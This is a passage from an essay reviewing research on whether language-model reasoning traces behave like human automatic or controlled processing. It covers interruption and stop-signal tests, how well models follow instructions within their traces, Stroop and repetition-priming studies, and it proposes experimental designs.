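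Some voice models can listen while they speak, so interruptions are part of their normal use. *EchoChain* (2026) interrupted such models in 200 conversations, and no model passed more than half of them. The researchers compared these conversations with versions in which the speakers took turns, and concluded that a substantial share of the failures came from the interruption itself. Some models continued their original reasoning, while others lost track of the interruption or of the original goal. However, these models may not have had much training in revising their reasoning after an interruption.

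Most of this evidence comes from open models, because the makers of closed models do not let outsiders edit a trace while the model is writing it. As a substitute, Wu and colleagues turned off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and had it write its thinking in the visible answer, where they could interrupt it. Leakage, panic and self-doubt all appeared, but the model performed far below its normal level, so the test is weak evidence of how it normally reasons.

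Researchers can interrupt closed models more easily when the models act as agents, because an update can arrive between actions instead of during the reasoning. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested this by interrupting models that navigate websites at points from 20% to 80% of the way through their usual sequence of actions. Large models such as Claude Opus 4.5 did best when the update came late, apparently because they could reuse what they had already done, while smaller models did worse the later it came. Wu and colleagues' finding that performance declines with late updates may therefore not apply to larger models, but the tasks are too different to be sure.

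### A stop-signal test for models

Wu and colleagues' hard stop requires a model to stop reasoning and give an answer. A cleaner test would ask only for the first. The instructions would give the model a code word and tell it to write "stopped", and nothing else, if the word appeared in its trace. The word would appear in a quarter of the problems, at a random point. The measure would be:

stopping time = number of tokens of reasoning written after the signal

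If the stop signal comes after token 400 and the model writes 12 more tokens of its calculation before "stopped", the stopping time is 12 tokens. Researchers don't need to infer this from a race model, because the reasoning leaves a continuous record. Typing leaves a similar record, but *A new paradigm and computational framework* points out that even skilled typists leave about 200 milliseconds between keystrokes, which is about as long as stopping takes, so the record gives only a rough estimate.

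A model's stopping time in tokens is not equivalent to a person's in milliseconds. A person needs time to perceive a signal, whereas a model's next token can depend on it. The ideal stopping time for a model is therefore zero, and the useful comparisons are between conditions for the same model.

The spread of stopping times would show what kind of failure occurred. People sometimes respond even when the stop signal appears together with the arrow, which gives them the most time to stop. Verbruggen and colleagues interpret this as a failure to start the stopping process. If a model either stopped within a few tokens or finished the whole problem, its failures would probably be of the same kind. A model that usually stopped after 50 or 100 tokens would have registered the signal but finished something first, such as the current step. The experimenters would report complete failures separately,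 since including them in an average would hide this difference.

Three additions would make the results easier to interpret:

- A second code word, which the model should ignore, would show whether it stops for the signal or for any strange text in its trace.
- A set of problems with no mention of signals would show whether expecting one changes the reasoning. A model might write shorter traces throughout, as people slow down when they wait for a signal.
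- Each model would take the test before and after training on interrupted traces from unrelated tasks. People usually get a practice block, so this makes the comparison fairer. If the failures disappeared, the unfamiliar format would be the likely cause.

The experimenters could compare practised with novel tasks by inventing two procedures of equal length, such as two sets of rules for rearranging a string of symbols. They would train one copy of a model on the first procedure and another on the second, then test both copies on both procedures. Each procedure would be practised for one copy and new to the other, so any difference in difficulty between the procedures would cancel out. The experimenters would give the signals at the same steps in each case and use only problems that the copies could solve without interruption.

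If practice makes a model's reasoning automatic in Shiffrin and Schneider's sense, stopping should take longer on the practised procedure, whereas practice should make no difference if the model behaves like the typists. A result like the typists' would not show that the model stops in the way people do. Logan and Irwin (2000) note that the race model fits key presses, arm movements and eye movements equally well but gives little insight into the processes that produce them, and a count of tokens has the same limitation.

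A separate part of the experiment would test corrections. Each problem would appear in three versions: with the correction partway through the trace, with the correction at the same point but the earlier trace deleted, and with the corrected problem from the start. The last version would show how well the model can do without an interruption. If deleting the trace improves accuracy, the outdated steps are interfering with the new ones, as outdated values did in Wang and Sun's experiments.

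The updates should also differ in how much earlier work they affect. In the triangle problem, changing "smallest" to "largest" leaves the list of possible side lengths intact, while changing the sides from 10 to 8 means working out a new list. A model that resumes its reasoning should write much less after the first change than after the second. If it writes the same amount after both, it is probably starting over, even if it gets the right answer.

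## Sensitivity to instructions: telling a model how to reason

A controlled process changes when a person receives a new instruction, but an automatic process continues unchanged, as Shiffrin and Schneider found when they swapped the targets and distractors their participants had trained on.

An instruction to a language model can specify what to solve or how to reason. Asking for the largest perimeter of a triangle instead of the smallest changes the problem, so any useful model responds to it. Telling the model to reason in French, or to work backwards from the goal, does not change the correct answer. A model could ignore such an instruction and still be right, so instructions about how to reason are a better test of the criterion.

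Instructions about how to reason can specify either the strategy or the form of the trace, such as its language or punctuation. Most experiments have used instructions about form, because a computer program can check whether the model followed them.

### The same instruction in the trace and in the answer

Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, paired 300 questions with one instruction each. The questions ranged from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The last column below estimates how often a model would comply by accident if it ignored the instruction and reasoned in English as usual:

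| Instruction for the reasoning | Items | Compliance by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Use only a named language | 52 | 27% |
| Stay under a word limit | 53 | Up to 20% |
| End with an exact sentence, such as a notice that AI produced the reasoning | 49 | 0% |
| Put everything in JSON, a structured data format | 47 | 0% |
| Use only capital letters | 43 | 0% |
| Use no commas | 56 | Close to 0% |

The 27% comes from the 14 of 52 language items that ask for English. Kwon and colleagues chose the 20% by setting each word limit so that a fifth of GPT-OSS-120B's ordinary traces would fall below it. The other models usually write longer traces, so they would meet the limit by accident less often.

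The researchers tested six open reasoning models with 14 to 671 billion parameters. They applied the same instruction either to the model's trace or to reasoning it had to write out in the visible answer. Average compliance was 15.6% in the trace and 57.3% in the answer. The best model, Qwen3-235B, complied 25.0% of the time in its trace and 78.7% in its answer. No model produced a trace in capital letters or JSON when asked to, although GPT-OSS-120B used JSON correctly in 75% of its answers.

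Even the 15.6% overstates how far the instructions shaped the traces, because a model that ignored every instruction would still pass the 14 English items and up to 11 of the word limits, about 8% of the total.

The comparison with the answer is uneven because the instructions are easier to follow there. By the time a model writes its answer, it has usually solved the problem in the trace and only has to put a finished explanation into the requested form. In the trace, it has to solve the problem and follow the form at the same time. The explanation in the answer is also likely to be shorter than the original reasoning, which makes the word limit easier to meet. The 42-point gap therefore reflects both where the model has to follow the instructions and how difficult the task is there.

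Kwon and colleagues tested whether ambiguity about which part of the output counted as reasoning affected compliance. They named the markers that enclose the trace for three models, and compliance hardly changed.

Compliance in the trace was also lower on harder questions. Across the five question sources, compliance rose with the model's accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.78. Each correlation is based on only five data points, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 0.39 to 0.10 after the researchers controlled for trace length.

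*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (Yueh-Han et al., 2026) also found that models follow instructions far less often in their reasoning traces than in their answers.

### Reasoning can weaken obedience in the answer

A reasoning trace often makes it harder for a model to keep following an unusual instruction. If the trace worked like controlled processing in people, it should make this easier.

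*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on requests with rules attached, such as writing at least 400 words or mentioning AI three times. It compared direct answers with answers given after step-by-step reasoning. On IFEval, a set of 541 requests, 13 of 14 models followed fewer rules after reasoning. Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. On a second set, with more complex combinations of rules, every model did worse after reasoning, though some by very little.

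Li and colleagues then read the cases where reasoning had changed the result. Reasoning helped with exact formats and odd requirements, such as using the letter *q* six times. It hurt when the model planned the content and neglected a simple rule, or added something well-meant that broke one, such as an English explanation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

They also found that models attended less to the words stating the rules when they answered after reasoning. Part of this drop is trivial, because the attention weights at each position add up to one, so a longer text leaves less for each word. But in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the drop was larger when reasoning led the model to break a rule than when it helped, and the length of the reasoning did not predict obedience. Some of the lost attention may therefore matter, but the researchers did not test whether restoring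 it would improve obedience.

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) attached one to three rules about the answer to each of 420 mathematics problems. Qwen3-14B, the best of the 23 reasoning models they tested, followed all the rules on 50.7% of the problems.

To find out whether training was responsible, they trained several models themselves and measured compliance before and after. Training Qwen2.5-7B on another model's long traces raised its average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 13.6% to 23.1%, but lowered its full compliance from 16.0% to 7.9% (67 problems to 33). Reinforcement learning on the original model lowered compliance less, to 10.5%. These models rarely followed the instructions even before this training, so the result may not apply to a model that usually does.

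Fu and colleagues found that models followed instructions less after longer traces, which conflicts with Li and colleagues' result. Harder problems produce longer traces, so difficulty could explain this correlation. But a small model also followed instructions less when Fu's team forced it to keep reasoning about the same school arithmetic problems. The two studies may be compatible if length matters only when traces become very long, as they often do in mathematics.

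### A habit, a gap in training or an awkward format

Kwon and colleagues suggest that the low compliance in traces comes from training. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models rewards correct answers at scale and gives little weight to the trace, so nothing teaches a model to obey instructions there. Their fine-tuning experiment supports this, because a limit imposed by the network's design would not have changed so easily. Compliance in GPT-OSS-20B's traces rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. Compliance with instructions to use capital letters rose from 0% to 35%, and with instructions to use JSON from 0% to 9%. Further fine-tuning brought overall compliance to 44%.

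Another explanation is that the models have a fixed habit of starting and continuing their traces. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found that failures to comply concentrate at the opening words of the trace. Habit can also affect the choice of strategy. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that, in models trained on other models' traces, this choice correlated with irrelevant wording rather than with the structure of the problem. Such a choice resembles an automatic process, which starts when a familiar stimulus appears. But the habit can't be completely fixed, because DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in the requested language every time.

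The habit and the training are compatible explanations, since training could have created the habit. A third possibility is that reasoning in capitals or JSON produces more mistakes, in which case training for correct answers would discourage it.

The evidence for this third explanation is weaker. The longer fine-tuning lowered accuracy to 68%, but Kwon and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to training material that differed from the test questions. In Fu and colleagues' tests, rules about the answer reduced accuracy in most models, in one case from 59.8% to 36.4%. If the rules competed with difficult reasoning, the loss should have been greatest on the hardest problems, but in the four models that Fu's team examined by type of problem, the loss was larger on school arithmetic than on competition mathematics.

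Qwen3-235B's results also count against the third explanation. On school arithmetic, its compliance was 69.8 points lower in the trace than in the answer, so compliance in the trace was at most about 30%. An awkward format should interfere little with solving problems that easy. The low compliance is therefore most likely a habit that training produced and more training can change.

None of this shows that people would succeed where the models fail. People probably control the topic of their thoughts better than the form. Someone can decide to think about a holiday, but would hardly know how to think about it without commas. Some formal instructions have a human counterpart. For example, a bilingual person can work through a sum in either language. A fair comparison would have people reason in writing or aloud under the same rules as the models. Until someone runs it, low compliance with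 rules about commas and capitals is weak evidence that a model's reasoning is automatic.

### Instructions that change the strategy

People can follow instructions about strategy, and they also change strategy without being told. *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people used different strategies to solve logic problems, and tests whether models can do the same when asked.

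In one of their puzzles, each of three people always tells the truth or always lies. A says that if C is truthful, then B is a liar. B says that A is truthful if and only if C is a liar. C says that A is truthful.

One strategy is to assume something and look for a contradiction. If A is a liar, then C's statement is false, so C is a liar too. But A's statement applies only if C is truthful, so it would be true, which is impossible for a liar. A must therefore be truthful, which means C is truthful as well and B is a liar.

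Another strategy is to build a chain of deductions. C's statement means A and C are of the same kind. B's statement is true only if they are of different kinds, so B is a liar. That makes A's statement true, so A and C are both truthful. The answer is the same, but this strategy involves no false assumption.

Zhang and colleagues described a strategy in the prompt and read 100 responses for each condition to see which strategy the model had used. A response could count under more than one. The table shows how often responses used each strategy, with and without an instruction to do so:

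| Strategy | Phi-4, instructed | Phi-4, no instruction | R1-Distill, instructed | R1-Distill, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposition | 99% | 88% | 81% | 64% |
| Chain of deductions | 61% | 12% | 53% | 11% |
| Repeatedly combining intermediate conclusions | 81% | 12% | 78% | 34% |
| Joining statements into one conclusion | 55% | 17% | 32% | 2% |

These rates are much higher than the rates of compliance with instructions to use capitals or JSON. Both models favoured supposition, but they often used a different strategy when instructed to. R1-Distill is a small reasoning model, so instructions can change even a reasoning model's habitual strategy.

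Telling the models which strategy to use barely changed their accuracy. Phi-4 solved 47.2% of the puzzles with no strategy specified and between 45.1% and 49.0% with each of the four strategies. The strategies may work equally well on these puzzles, or the models may have changed their wording more than their reasoning.

At least one of the four instructions led Phi-4 to the right answer on 82.9% of the puzzles. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing the best strategy for each puzzle would help a great deal. But the models' outputs were partly random, and four independent attempts with a 47% chance each would produce at least one correct answer 92% of the time. The 82.9% therefore does not show that different puzzles suit different strategies. The right comparison would be four attempts under the same instruction.

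A ban on certain strategies did affect accuracy. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied correct answers that models had reached by shortcuts, such as guessing or trying out numbers. One problem, meant to test number theory, asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model instead estimated the sixth root, then searched nearby numbers until a product matched.

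The strongest instruction against shortcuts lowered accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 50.6% to 37.3%. Correct answers without a shortcut fell only from 41.2% to 35.2% of all problems, while correct answers with one fell from 9.4% to 2.1%, so the instruction mainly removed what it prohibited. It also allowed models to decline a problem, which they did 27.3% of the time, and this may explain some of the change. Another weakness is that the automatic judge caught only 61% of the shortcuts that human experts had confirmed.

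Asking for a particular method is a stricter test than banning one. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) collected techniques from human solutions to competition problems and told models to use them. An attempt succeeded only if the proof was correct and a judge model found that it made substantive use of the technique. GPT-5.6 Sol adapted best, but the ranking only compares models with each other and does not show how often any of them switched technique. In separate tests, prompts could make proofs shorter or simpler, but each model largely kept its own style.

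Models with similar ability may also differ in how well they follow instructions. *CircuChain* (Ravishankara, 2026) gave models 100 tasks on electrical circuits and told them which method and sign conventions to use. GPT-5 solved 66% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 65%. The study attributes all of GPT-5's failures to broken instructions, compared with 7 of Claude's 35. However, GPT-5 classified the failures, and another model agreed with its division between broken instructions and other errors in only 80% of a sample. Many of these failures had the right size but the wrong sign, which could also be an ordinary slip.

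### Testing whether the computation changes

All these studies infer a model's strategy from what it writes. A model could find the answer in its usual way and then write out the steps in the requested order. A better experiment would use problems on which different strategies require different amounts of work.

Working backwards is a good candidate for a strategy to prescribe. Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *LAMBADA* that searching for a proof from the known facts can generate a rapidly growing number of possible conclusions, while searching back from the goal is often much shorter. Experimenters could construct puzzles that favour either direction.

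In a spreading puzzle, each fact would lead to three others, but only one rule would lead to the goal and to each fact on the way to it. With four steps between start and goal, a forward search could produce 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 facts, whereas a backward search would need four steps. A converging puzzle would be the mirror image, so working forwards would be short and working backwards long. Each model would solve both kinds under both instructions:

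direction effect = (*F*ₛ − *F*꜀) − (*B*ₛ − *B*꜀)

*F* and *B* are the average numbers of tokens in the trace when the model is told to work forwards or backwards, and *s* and *c* stand for spreading and converging puzzles. Suppose a model told to work forwards writes 600 tokens on spreading puzzles and 100 on converging ones, and when told to work backwards it writes 100 on spreading puzzles and 600 on converging ones. The effect is 500 − (−500) = 1,000 tokens. If the instruction changes only the presentation, the same puzzles produce long traces under both instructions, and the effect is close to zero.

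As a control, some prompts would let the model solve the puzzle in any way but ask it to present the solution backwards, which should have little effect. The puzzles would also have to be too hard for the model to solve without a trace. Otherwise it could search internally, and the traces would not differ in length. The experimenters would note which direction each model uses by default, because following an instruction to use the other direction also requires it to maintain a goal against a habit.

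Experimenters could check the result by replacing the intermediate goal the model had just written with a different one. A model that was working backwards would then look for a rule leading to the new goal, while one that already had the solution would return to the old path.

Experimenters could run a similar test by instructing a model to check its answer by a second method. To calculate 47 × 36, the model might first add 47 × 30 and 47 × 6. The experimenters would change the second product in its trace from 282 to 272, making the total 1,682. If the model then subtracts 3 × 36 from 50 × 36, it will get 1,692 and expose the error, because this calculation doesn't use the altered number. A model that only appears to check would confirm 1,682.

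Other prompts would call for no check, or for one that repeats the first method. Some traces would contain no planted error, to show how often the model raises false alarms. If the instruction changes the computation, checking with a second method should catch more planted errors than repeating the first, without raising more false alarms.

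## Overriding a habitual response: the Stroop task and repetition priming

Instructions are hardest to follow when they go against a habitual response, the one that training or practice has made strongest. If a chain of thought works like controlled processing, it should help a model override such a response. To test this, researchers need to know how the model answers without written reasoning. Two 2026 studies measured this, one using the Stroop task and the other using repetition priming, in which seeing a word affects how a person or model processes it the next time.

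### Why reading interferes with naming colours

In the Stroop task, a person sees colour words in coloured ink and names the ink. When the word RED appears in blue, the correct answer is "blue". People respond more slowly when the word and the ink do not match than when they do. Neutral items, such as XXXX in blue, make it possible to split this difference into two parts, which *Electrophysiological Explorations of the Bilingual Advantage* defines as follows:

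interference = (response time on mismatched items) − (response time on neutral items)

facilitation = (response time on neutral items) − (response time on matching items)

Suppose a person takes 800 milliseconds on mismatched items, 700 on neutral ones and 660 on matching ones. Compared with neutral items, the mismatched words slow the person by 100 milliseconds and the matching words speed them up by 40.

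Psychologists regard reading as automatic because people in the Stroop task read the word even when told to ignore it. The interference runs mostly one way, since the ink colour hardly slows people who read the words aloud instead. Practice is probably the reason, because people read words far more often than they name colours, and the letters R-E-D stand for the same word every time. This kind of consistent mapping produced automatic detection in Shiffrin and Schneider's experiments.

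In the Stroop task, people slow down when the word doesn't match the ink color, which is a sign that the habit of reading the word is interfering. They still name nearly all the colors correctly, a sign that they can control the habit.

### Naming colours in long lists

Patel, Wang and Fan gave the Stroop task to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (2025; final version in *PNAS Nexus*, June 2026). Each image showed 1 to 40 words, and the model had to either read the words or name their colours. The images contained colour words shown in the colour they named, colour words shown in a different colour, a mixture of the two, neutral words related to offices, or strings of the letter X.

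The models read the words almost perfectly and named the colours of matching words well even in long lists. But GPT-4o's accuracy in naming the colours of mismatched words fell from 91% with five words to 57% with ten and 15% with 40, according to the EurekAlert! press release *AI fails classic attention test*. Claude's accuracy was stable up to 20 words but fell to 24% with 40. In mixed lists, accuracy on the mismatched words dropped to nearly zero. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) gives lower figures for lists of 40 mismatched words, 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear.

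List length alone cannot explain the fall in accuracy, because the models were nearly perfect on strings of X. They could evidently find each item, keep their place and name its colour when there was no word to read.

The fall is also too large to be explained by longer lists giving a model more chances to make a mistake. If 91% is the share of individual words that GPT-4o got right, independent mistakes would keep it at 91% for any list length. If 91% is the share of lists without a mistake, GPT-4o got each word right about 98% of the time, and independent mistakes would lower the share to 83% for ten words and 47% for 40. GPT-4o scored far below both predictions.

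A January 2025 abstract in Patel, Wang and Fan's *Supplementary Materials* (2025) describes accuracy as falling "toward chance levels", whereas the final abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, describes a near-total collapse. With four colours, a model that guessed would get about 25% of the mismatched words right, while one that read the words would get none. The near-zero accuracy in mixed lists therefore suggests that the models were reading the words rather than guessing, and Dolan reports that they did revert to reading.

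The models' own answers may have made this worse. When RED appears in red, the answer "red" is correct for both colour naming and reading. After a few matching words, a model's earlier answers fit either task, and after one slip they include an example of the wrong task. The experimenters could test this by replacing the model's earlier answers with correct ones as it works through the list. If accuracy recovered, the collapse would come partly from the model copying its own mistakes.

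The comparison with people is also uneven. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that people stay about 95% accurate even in tests lasting up to an hour. But a person looks at one word at a time, whereas the models received all 40 in a single image. Giving the models 40 images with one word each, in the same conversation, would be closer to the human task.

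The main results are also dated, because both models came out in 2024. In September 2025 the researchers ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRadar quotes them as finding only "slight" improvements.

### Whether the design of transformers is to blame

Patel and colleagues conclude that transformers are fundamentally limited in resolving conflict. Patel told Dolan that the models have no explicit mechanism for giving a rule priority over a competing habit, so an instruction can only weaken the habit, not block it. According to the published abstract, the models also fail to increase control as interference rises.

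Other experiments suggest that models can do this over short sequences. People usually do better on a mismatched item when the one before it was also mismatched, an effect called conflict adaptation. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, tested for this effect in 13 open models that accept both images and text. Each image contained two colour words, and Hu measured the probability that the model gave to the correct colour of the second. When the second word was mismatched, 12 of the 13 models gave its correct colour a higher probability if the first word was also mismatched. The other model already got every item right.

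Hu also found a group of internal features in a 4-billion-parameter model that were more active when both words were mismatched. Switching them off raised the error rate on a mismatched second word from 17.5% to 59.2% after a matching word, and from 2.5% to 20.8% after a mismatched one. It hardly affected matching words. These features therefore seem to help the model handle conflict.

However, Hu notes that a mismatch may make the task clearer. If the first word is RED printed in blue and the model answers "blue", its answer is an example of colour naming that it can follow for the second word. If the first word is RED printed in red, the answer "red" doesn't help, because it is correct for both reading the word and naming the colour. This would produce the same pattern as conflict adaptation without the model detecting any conflict. It would also fit the poor results on mixed lists, where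 some of the model's earlier answers are uninformative.

Larger models also handle conflict better. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, tested 47 models on 4,410 problems, including Stroop and flanker tasks and photographs with misleading labels. The performance gap between matching and mismatched items shrank as parameter count grew. On the hardest mismatched items, however, small models scored at chance while larger ones scored below it. The larger models chose the misleading answer more often than they would have by guessing, so they had processed the distractor well enough to be misled by it.

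Wang and colleagues compare this with people who must answer very quickly, and treat parameter count as the counterpart of human processing time. A written trace would be a closer counterpart, since it gives the same model more processing time.

Some errors may also come from misunderstanding the question. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026), the researchers asked models "What color is the word in this image?", which could refer to the ink or to the colour the word names. They tried two wordings with one model and found interference with both, but its size depended on how specific the question was.

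These results cast doubt on the claim that transformers cannot resolve such conflicts, but they are compatible with the narrower claim that the models Patel and colleagues tested could not keep resolving them over a long list. Patel accepts that more training might fix the problem, but says it would produce a task-specific skill rather than general control.

### Whether a workaround counts as control

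According to TechRadar, GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode can do the Stroop task perfectly by writing and running code. Patel told Dolan that solving the task with code or chain-of-thought reasoning is "really just avoiding it". People can cheat similarly by blurring their vision so they cannot read the words.

One reply is that a workaround chosen to serve the goal is itself a form of control. A person who blurs their vision has realised that reading will interfere and acted to prevent it. This meets Moors's definition of control, because the person's goal of not reading causes them not to read.

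Patel is right that the task tests inhibition, the ability to hold back a response that has already started. A person whose vision is too blurred to read has no reading response to hold back, so their perfect score is not evidence of inhibition. But inhibition is only one part of executive control, which *Electrophysiological Explorations of the Bilingual Advantage* calls an umbrella term that also covers decision making and switching between tasks. A model that works around its weakness may lack inhibition and still have some of these other abilities.

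The reply only works if the model chose the workaround because of the goal. A model might run code on every image because its training rewarded that. Patel says that some of the models were inconsistent about using code, so they may have chosen it when they needed it or used it at random. Experimenters could tell the difference by counting how often a model runs code on different lists. If it uses code to avoid interference, it should do so more often for mismatched words than for strings of X, and more often for 40 mismatched words than for five.

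Patel's objection is stronger for code than for written reasoning. Code can read the colours directly from the pixels, so the words never compete with them. When the model reasons in writing, the same network processes the same image and still has to name each colour while the word is there. Writing could help in two ways. The model might repeat the instruction before each word, as a person might mutter "ink, not word", which keeps the goal active while the conflict remains. Or it might write down the word and the ink colour separately, then copy its answer from the ink column, which is closer to a workaround. Either could also explain the gains from written reasoning on the flanker task.

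### Repetition priming in base and instruction-tuned models

Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, apply Shiffrin and Schneider's two labels to language models. They tested seven base models and eight instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In their main experiment, a model classified a series of nouns as living or nonliving. Each of 182 target nouns appeared four times, with a lag of 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances.

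The models wrote no reasoning. Ren and Wang measured the probabilities that each model gave to the two possible answers:

margin = log *P*(correct answer) − log *P*(incorrect answer)

priming = (margin at a later appearance) − (margin at the first appearance)

Suppose a model gives "living" a probability of 90% the first time it sees "tiger" and 99% the next time. With natural logarithms, the margin rises from 2.2 to 4.6, so priming is 2.4. A negative value means repetition has lowered the margin, although the model may still answer correctly.

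| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Priming by the fourth appearance | +5.0 to +6.9 | −4.1 to +3.8 |
| Models in which priming fell significantly with lag | 0 of 7 | 5 of 8 |
| Average priming with the earlier answers removed | +0.4 to +1.4 | −4.8 to −0.6 |

The lag results in the table are corrected for the number of tests. In two instruction-tuned models, Mistral and Qwen2.5-14B, priming was negative by the fourth appearance. Within the Qwen2.5 family, priming declined steadily with model size in the instruction-tuned models but stayed about the same in the base models.

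A second experiment asked the models to complete sentences such as "James had to see his doctor about his ___", where the target was "rash". Each of the 21 target words was the intended answer to four different sentences. Priming again fell with lag in the instruction-tuned models but not in the base models, but it was now positive in every model, including the two in which it had been negative before. Whether priming is negative therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

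To find out how the models used earlier appearances, Ren and Wang ranked attention heads by how well their attention to those appearances predicted priming, then switched off the top ten. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, this lowered priming from 6.89 to 2.62. Switching off ten random heads lowered it only to 6.12. In the instruction-tuned version, switching off the top ten barely changed priming, which went from 2.05 to 1.97.

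They conclude that base models process repeated words automatically, because priming is strong, does not depend on lag and partly remains when the earlier answers are missing. They describe processing in instruction-tuned models as controlled, because priming there depends on the context and fades with lag.

### Whether fading with lag is a sign of control

The human results weaken this conclusion. Ren and Wang had 40 people classify ten of the same nouns. Their average response time fell from 648 milliseconds at a noun's first appearance to 539 at its fourth, and the speedup was smaller at longer lags. In a version of the sentence task with 38 other people, the share who produced the target word rose from 11.2% with no earlier exposure to 41.7% after three exposures, and this increase was also smaller at longer lags.

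Ren and Wang call this a hybrid profile, with the lag sensitivity of instruction-tuned models and the consistently positive priming of base models. But they also note that the decline in response-time priming fits Elinor McKone's earlier work on short-term implicit memory, which affects people without any attempt to remember. If an automatic effect like this fades with lag in people, fading alone cannot be a sign of control, because a memory can weaken without any goal directing it.

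A simpler explanation for the stability of priming in base models is that they copy their earlier answers. After a word first appears, the context contains both the word and the model's answer, such as "tiger" followed by "living". When "tiger" appears again, the model can copy that answer. The answer stays in the context, so copying would produce strong priming at any lag. The experiment with attention heads fits this explanation, because removing the heads that attend to earlier appearances of a word removed most of the priming.

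Replacing the earlier answers with dots, which prevents direct copying, cut priming in the base models to about 15% of its usual size. The remaining priming faded with lag, more like priming in people. In six of the seven models, it was 18% to 26% smaller at a lag of 15 than at a lag of 1, although Ren and Wang report no test of this decline.

The experiment with attention heads is weaker evidence about the instruction-tuned models. Their attention to earlier appearances barely correlated with priming, so ranking the heads by that correlation was unlikely to find the important ones. The comparison between base and instruction-tuned models is also confounded because only the instruction-tuned models saw the task in a chat format. The difference in lag sensitivity held across three wordings of the prompt in Llama 3, but testing the instruction-tuned models without the chat format would show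 whether the format matters.

Negative priming is an odd sign of control. Repeating the word "tiger" doesn't change whether a tiger is living, so if the goal of classifying words correctly directed the model's processing, repetition shouldn't lower the odds of the correct answer. In Qwen2.5-14B, it divided those odds by about 60. Ren and Wang acknowledge that later training may have taught these models to avoid repetition in general. Such avoidance would be a new habit that interferes with the task.

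A test with reversed labels is closer to Shiffrin and Schneider's experiments. The models first learned to label living and nonliving things A and B, and then the labels swapped. None of the base models showed the interference that people showed after a similar swap in the 1977 experiments. The base version of Llama 3 had a higher average margin for words it had already classified under the old labels than for new words (5.02 versus 4.02), and it got all of them right.

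Ren and Wang take the remaining benefit as evidence of automatic processing, because it depends on the word, not the label. But an automatic response should have pulled the model towards the old label. Three appearances may be too few to make a response automatic, since Shiffrin and Schneider's participants practised for thousands of trials. The test shows that some base models benefit from having seen a word before, but not that they have trouble changing their response to it.

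A better test would keep the lag constant and change the goal. The experimenters would plant wrong answers in the context, such as "tiger" followed by "nonliving". In half of the prompts, they would also tell the model that earlier answers may be wrong and that it should judge every word afresh. If the wrong answers had the same effect with or without the warning, priming would be automatic in the sense of the fifth criterion. If the warning removed their effect without making the model worse at judging words it had not seen before, the model would be adjusting its use of the context to suit its goal.

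### A Stroop task with and without a trace

To find out what written reasoning adds, experimenters could use a version of the Stroop task that needs no images. The model would see rows of repeated words and report how many words each row contains:

| Type of row | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | two two | 2 |
| Neutral | lamp lamp | 2 |
| Mismatched | four four | 2 |

A single row would be too easy for current models, so each prompt would contain a long list of rows of one type. The measure would be:

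interference = (accuracy on neutral rows) − (accuracy on mismatched rows)

Each model would answer immediately, after writing a chain of thought, and after a row of dots of the same length as that chain of thought. Comparing the three conditions would show how much of any benefit from the chain of thought comes from extra computation.

A fourth condition would help show whether the trace overrides the habit or bypasses it. The experimenters would fill the trace with repetitions of the instruction, such as "count the words and ignore what they say", without mentioning any particular row. This text could keep the goal active but would contain none of the answers.

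| What reduces interference | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Dots, as much as the model's own trace | Extra computation is enough |
| The repeated instruction, as much as the model's own trace, but not dots | The trace helps the model keep to its goal, and the model overrides the habit |
| Only the model's own trace | The model writes out the count and so works around the habit |
| None of them | Written text does not help with this habit |

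The third row of the table would leave some doubt, because a model's own trace could also contain better reminders than the experimenters' text. The experimenters could check by telling the model not to number or tally the words in its trace. If interference returned, the tally was probably a workaround. They would have to confirm that the trace contained no numbering or tally, since models often don't follow instructions about their traces.

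A trace might also seem to reduce interference just by making the whole task easy. Suppose a model that answers immediately gets 90% of neutral rows and 60% of mismatched rows right, and with a trace it gets 100% of both. The gap has disappeared, but the list may now be too short to reveal interference. The experimenters would therefore lengthen the list in each condition until accuracy on neutral rows was about 90%, and then compare the mismatched rows.

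The type of error would provide further evidence. For "four four", the answer 4 comes from reading the word, while 3 is an ordinary miscount. A trace that improves counting in general should reduce both kinds of error, but one that helps the model override its habit should mainly reduce reading errors.

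## Effort: trace length, and tasks on which deliberation makes people worse

Controlled processing has limited capacity, so it takes longer when there is more to do, and psychologists often use response time to measure mental effort. People also tend to put in more effort where it is worthwhile. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 12 million games and found that players thought longer in positions where extra thought was more useful. The relationship was stronger in better players.

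Effort can also do harm. People who describe a face in words become worse at recognising it, probably because words capture faces poorly.

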